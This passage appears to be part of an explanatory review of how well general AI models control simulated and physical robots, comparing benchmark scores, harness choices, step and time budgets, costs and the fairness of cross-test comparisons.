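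The change is even clearer on the LIBERO arm tasks. A version of Embodied-R1.5 with an added movement module, trained on LIBERO data, succeeded 97.3% of the time. When Berman and colleagues tested general models that moved the gripper themselves, none succeeded more than 5.5% of the time. Within months, however, Astra solved nearly every task in several variants with some extra help.

Specialised training may keep its advantage longer in spatial perception. *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026; a different Li from the RoboClaw study) reports that on three spatial benchmarks, its largest robot-oriented model beat every proprietary model tested. But answering spatial questions is only part of running the loop. Better general models can also improve specialised ones, by serving as stronger starting points or writing better training data, as Gemini 3 Pro did for REAL.

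Training a small model that only matches a large one could still be worthwhile if the small model runs on the robot. Mi and colleagues chose a small model to suit limited robot hardware, but ran it on a cloud server in their physical tests.

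## How well do these agents perform?

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2025 on eight kinds of household task, including setting a table. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 24.53 out of 100, and even that low figure overstates how well the agents could act.

### Scores in the simulated home

Three of the eight tasks require a written answer instead of a change to the room: counting objects, choosing a gift from a set, and working out what a button does. The table shows scores for the best model overall (Gemini 2.5 Pro), the best at setting tables (GPT-5) and the worst overall (Llama 3.2).

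| Task | What earns points | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Correct answers | 48.00 | 36.00 | 6.00 |
| Selecting gifts | Correct answers | 68.06 | 69.06 | 6.80 |
| Understanding buttons | Correct answers | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Building blocks | Similarity to a target shape | 10.00 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Blocks in the right place | 5.05 | 6.03 | 4.60 |
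| Setting tables | A sensible and neat layout | 26.68 | 28.68 | 4.67 |
| Tidying rooms | Share of items put away correctly | 22.77 | 16.00 | 0.42 |
| Packing a suitcase | Points for each suitable item | 12.38 | 9.50 | 0 |

The counting and gift tasks, which need only a written answer, supply 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's points. On the five tasks scored on what the agent did to the room, Gemini averages only about 15.4 and GPT-5 about 12.8. The button task also needs only a written answer, but the agent has to try the buttons first, and no model scored above 5 on it.

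The jigsaw scores are a poor measure of skill. Llama 3.2 nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen-VL-plus, the second-worst model overall, had the second-highest jigsaw score. A few blocks probably end up in the right place whatever the agent does.

GPT-5 could have scored 28.68 for setting tables by leaving every table slightly neater or by arranging a few well and ignoring the rest, so the score doesn't show how many tables it set properly. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many episodes timed out or stalled. The low scores could come from slow responses, repeating failed calls, or calling `finish_task()` too soon, and each would need a different fix.

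### Chores for a humanoid

Newer models can do much more, though not reliably. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, a test with ten tasks on a simulated Unitree G1. The robot has two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

For each task, the model gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. The harness then keeps only the files the model wrote, such as notes and code. Ten scored episodes follow in rooms the model hasn't seen, and each starts with a fresh copy of those files. Full success scores 100, and partial progress earns part of that.

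| Model | Score | Full successes in 100 episodes | Average score in the other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 | 22 |

The last column follows from the other two. Partial credit adds 10 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and nearly 15 to Claude Fable 5.2's.

Success depended heavily on the task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. Navigation and these three tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six tasks, which include making a chess move and watering plants, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

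Nearly every model failed at two ordinary chores. In 90 attempts to put a dish into a dishwasher rack, only five dishes ended up there. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Artificial Analysis had allowed the models five rounds of practice, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain these results.

### Twelve simulated benchmarks

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covers many more bodies. It comes from a joint research team linked to SenseNova, SenseTime's family of AI models. Where a benchmark had training demonstrations, Astra used them beforehand to write a package of notes, reference movements and helper programs, which the researchers then froze. They let most episodes run to ten times the normal step budget and recorded success at both the normal and extended budgets. The table gives success rates as percentages.

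| Benchmark | Main challenge | Best earlier result | Astra, normal steps | Astra, up to 10 times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | Chains of arm movements | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
| LIBERO-PRO | Altered versions of arm tasks | 92.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Longer chains | 44.0 | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| SIMPLE | Humanoid walking and handling | 92.5 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| VLN-CE RxR | Following route instructions | 76.5 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
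| VLN-CE R2R | Following route instructions | 81.3 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| DexJoCo | Tool use with robot hands | 40.3 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| RoboDojo | Two-armed manipulation | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| RoboLab | Arm tasks without demonstrations | 42.9 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| Bench2Dex | Two robot hands together | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| BEHAVIOR | Long household activities | 14.8 | 37.0 | Not run |
| LHPR-VLN | Long navigation tasks | 5.3 | 25.4 | 28.9 |

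Only the first four results are near-perfect. The earlier results all used the normal step budget, so the fair comparison is with the fourth column. In that column, Astra is far ahead of the earlier results on DexJoCo, level with them on Bench2Dex and slightly behind on RoboDojo. Some of the earlier results also came from agents built on Astra.

Studying demonstrations raised the agent's success rate on four SIMPLE tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. The benefit shrinks when the test tasks differ from the demonstrated ones.

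Extra steps help when the agent can undo its mistakes. In RoboDojo's "Push T" task, Astra succeeded in one of five episodes with the normal step budget and in all five with a longer one. In a pouring task, it succeeded in three of five episodes with either budget. In one episode, it tipped over a cup, and extra steps could not recover the spilled liquid.

### One model, many RoboDojo scores

Astra's first results on RoboDojo drew attention because the model had received no special training for robots. Williams reports that it was briefly the top-rated model on the benchmark, ahead of robot models such as π0.5 and MolmoAct2. The SenseNova team cites an earlier evaluation in which other general models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials.

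Astra has no single RoboDojo score. The SenseNova team tried several harnesses within the normal step budget, using a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for the benchmark.

| Set-up | Success (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9 | – |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 executes them unchecked | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Astra moves the grippers itself | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8 | 2.8 |
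| Astra moves the grippers after studying demonstrations | 29.7 | 9.6 |
| Astra studies demonstrations and reviews π0.5's movements | 54.2 | 19.3 |

The last set-up has about twice the success rate of the fourth but uses seven times as many tokens, so it uses more than three times as many tokens per success. The team's leaderboard entry, which also let Astra choose how many movements to send at once, reached 49.2%. With the longer step budget, Astra reached 81.9% without π0.5. Anyone quoting Astra's RoboDojo score therefore has to state the harness and budget used.

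### The value of exact data and second chances

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, measured how much of an agent's success comes from help that a robot wouldn't have. (This is a different Wang from the Thea study.) They tested eight coding agents, which can write and run programs as well as send commands directly. The main results cover 456 hard tasks, in up to three settings:

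- **Standard.** The agent sees only what the robot's sensors report and usually can't reset the scene. The simulator pauses between requests.
- **Privileged.** The agent can read the exact state of the simulator and start again as often as it likes. It then submits a recorded movement or a program, which a separate program replays and grades.
- **Realtime.** The rules are the same as in Standard, but the simulator keeps running while the agent thinks.

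The table shows the percentage of tests that five of the agents solved, with one attempt at each.

| Model | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391) | Realtime (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6 | 77.5 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0 | 59.3 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1 | 42.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 37.6 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.4 | 9.7 | 0 |

To find out what causes the drop from Privileged to Standard, Wang and colleagues gave Astra the missing help one piece at a time. On the 391 tasks with both settings, its success rate rose from 28% to 45% with exact object states, to 53% with unlimited resets and to 68% with both. Resets probably helped so much because Astra could save its progress and retry only the hard part.

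Placing objects, which is much of the work in setting a table, is harder in Standard than in Privileged, but the difference is smaller than for precise work such as assembling parts. Across the eight agents, attempts that reached a placing stage failed there 23% of the time in Privileged and 35% in Standard. For assembling parts, the failure rate rose from 34% to 80%. At the Standard rate for placing, three placements in a row would all succeed about 27% of the time, although that figure combines results from strong and weak agents.

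Astra failed the table-setting task in the Privileged setting. It spent 62 minutes placing two plates, and then the robot tipped over against the kitchen island on its way to the fridge.

### Physical robots

The SenseNova team ran Astra on eight physical platforms. Extra steps take time on a physical robot, so the team replaced the step budget with a time limit, normally 60 minutes. They also gave Astra guidance written by people instead of demonstrations, because new tasks often come without them. A person judged whether each attempt succeeded.

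| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Turning, approaching and stopping with a humanoid | 3 of 3 |
| Picking up and dropping objects with a humanoid | 2 of 3 |
| Folding cloth with a single arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three platforms | 0 of 11 |

The difference between the first and last rows is too large to be chance. Still, 11 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about a quarter. Two of the plug attempts ended when the arm's joints reported a collision fault that Astra couldn't recover from.

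Small changes in equipment or guidance made a large difference. With one pair of robot hands, Astra failed all three grasping attempts, then succeeded in all three after people supplied ready-made grasp commands. Using a single arm, Astra failed to put a flower in a vase because the gripper's camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase. On a two-armed robot, it moved the free arm to look at the vase from another angle and successfully inserted the flower.

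*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested a different skill, getting an unfamiliar robot dog to work at all. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees without robotics expertise tried to connect to the dog's sensors, write control software and detect a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1 and the other could not use Claude. Opus 4.1 by itself got stuck on connecting to the robot.

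Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did these tasks with no human help except from a researcher who plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 took about nine and a half, averaged over three trials.

Most of this work was programming, so the speed is weak evidence of how well Opus 4.7 can steer a body. The last task was to write a program that would bring the ball back. Opus 4.7 got the dog behind the ball but couldn't control its pushes well enough to succeed. The people who reached that stage had also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. After some practice, people who steered the dog by hand could bring the ball back by correcting their pushes when it went off course.

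### When the clock keeps running

The SenseNova team had Astra cook an egg in a simulated apartment that didn't pause while Astra was deciding what to do. Astra watched the pan through the robot's head camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, and the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set. By then the egg was charred.

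In another episode, the robot opened the fridge to store some milk, then started carrying fruit to the table, leaving the door open for nearly eight minutes. The door was shut by the end, so a test of the final state would have missed the mistake. The team describes only a handful of such episodes and gives no success rate.

Wang and colleagues tested agents on 54 tasks, mostly ones where timing is essential, first pausing the simulator while the agent reasoned and then letting it run. Astra solved 23 tasks with the simulator paused and 17 with it running. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4 and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. In 97% of the attempts the researchers sampled with the simulator running, the agent had written a program to control the robot. Astra won a badminton match 11–4 with a program that tracked the shuttlecock and swung the racket. It revised the program whenever play stopped.

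### Time and cost

Even Astra's near-perfect results took a long time. One LIBERO-PRO task, similar to setting a table, involves placing one mug on the left and another on the right. Astra succeeded in all 20 episodes, but they averaged 32 minutes each, while the table-setting agent has only three minutes to place three cups.

The SenseNova team estimates that a million tokens cost roughly a dollar, because nearly all of them are repeated input the provider has already stored. At that rate, an episode with the two mugs costs about 90 cents. Harder tasks cost far more, as these RoboDojo tasks show. Each had five episodes with the longer step budget.

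| Task | Successes | Average time per episode | Approximate cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 5 of 5 | 43 minutes | $10 |
| Hang mugs | 4 of 5 | 5.6 hours | $59 |
| Make toast | 2 of 5 | 13 hours | $128 |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0 of 5 | 19 hours | $138 |

Difficult episodes account for most of the cost, and many of them still fail. In one failed episode, Astra had already stored the laptop and hung up the headphones. It then went back to adjust an earcup, pulled the headphones off their stand, and ran out of steps before getting them back on.

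Nearly all of this time is computation. RoboDojo's normal step budgets allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, while Astra took an average of 55 minutes to compute what to do. Some of the delay comes from running Astra at maximum reasoning effort on the LIBERO tasks. A different Astra agent with low reasoning effort had already reached 92.6% on LIBERO-PRO, about six points lower.

On physical robots, slow thinking also uses up staff time and wears out hardware. An operator held an emergency stop throughout every trial. A single manipulation attempt with the humanoid took over an hour, and Astra spent about 90% of that time deliberating. Another robot's torso overheated during a flower-collecting task, which ended both attempts. Haoxiang You, a PhD student at Yale, told Williams that Astra is "not very useful" for robotics at present, though its abilities had shocked people in the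 field.

### Which comparisons are fair?

These tests differ in almost everything that affects a score, so the increase from 24.53 in 2025 to 71.0 or 100 in late 2026 doesn't establish a trend.

| Test | Body | Help before the scored attempt | What the main number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A virtual person | A prompt with a list of functions | Average score, mostly with partial credit |
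| Artificial Analysis | A simulated humanoid | Five practice episodes per task | Average score with partial credit |
| SenseNova team, simulation | Arms, hands, humanoids and mobile robots | Demonstrations, where available | Complete successes |
| SenseNova team, physical | Eight robot platforms | Guidance written by people | Complete successes |
| Wang and colleagues | Nine types of simulated robot | Task instructions | Complete successes on hard tasks |
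| Ilie and colleagues | A physical robot dog | Task instructions | Minutes per task |

The tests also differ in how much a single command does. In Zhang and colleagues' home environment, one call makes the agent walk to a cup and pick it up. In a soccer task from the Embodied First Exam, the agent must control two humanoids joint by joint. The 2025 models scored badly with much easier controls, so their scores and Astra's 33.6% can't measure the same ability.

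An agent's score can depend heavily on whether its thinking time counts. Anthropic paused its simulator between model calls in *Claude plays robotics*, and the SenseNova team's simulated benchmarks counted steps and ignored thinking time. An agent that needs half an hour for two mugs scores 100% under a step limit, but would probably score close to zero under the three-minute limit at the dining table if thinking time counted.

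Partial credit changes scores most when agents nearly finish a task. Astra averaged 40 points out of 100 over five episodes of storing the laptop and headphones, but it never completed the task, so it would have scored 0 without partial credit.

The same model can score very differently on the same benchmark depending on which tasks are used. Astra succeeded 98% of the time on the ten RoboLab tasks that the Galbot team chose, but 57.1% in the SenseNova team's evaluation.

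Comparisons within a single test are safer than comparisons across tests. In AA-Robotics-Sim, GPT-6.2 Astra had 61 full successes and Claude Fable 5.2 had 43, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Sol had 41, which is very weak evidence that Fable is better than Sol.

A model's ranking depends on its harness. On the Standard tests in the Embodied First Exam, GPT-6 Astra clearly outperformed Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, solving 34% to Opus's 26%, but was slightly behind in Anthropic's Claude Code, solving 22% to Opus's 25%. Wang and colleagues had to connect each model to the other company's harness through an adapter, which may have put the model at a disadvantage there.

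The most informative comparisons keep the model and tasks fixed and change one condition. For example, the SenseNova team tested two different step limits, and the exam was run with and without resets. The Thea experiments kept the model and tools fixed and changed the method, comparing Thea with methods based on SayCan and CaP-X.

Measuring progress requires giving newer models the same tests as older ones. In Project Fetch's test of programming a robot dog, Opus 4.1 failed at the first obstacle, while Opus 4.7 later finished five tasks in about 12 minutes. None of the 2026 studies repeated Zhang and colleagues' household tasks. Running Astra in that home, with the same function catalogue and the same three minutes, would show how much table-setting agents have improved since 2025.
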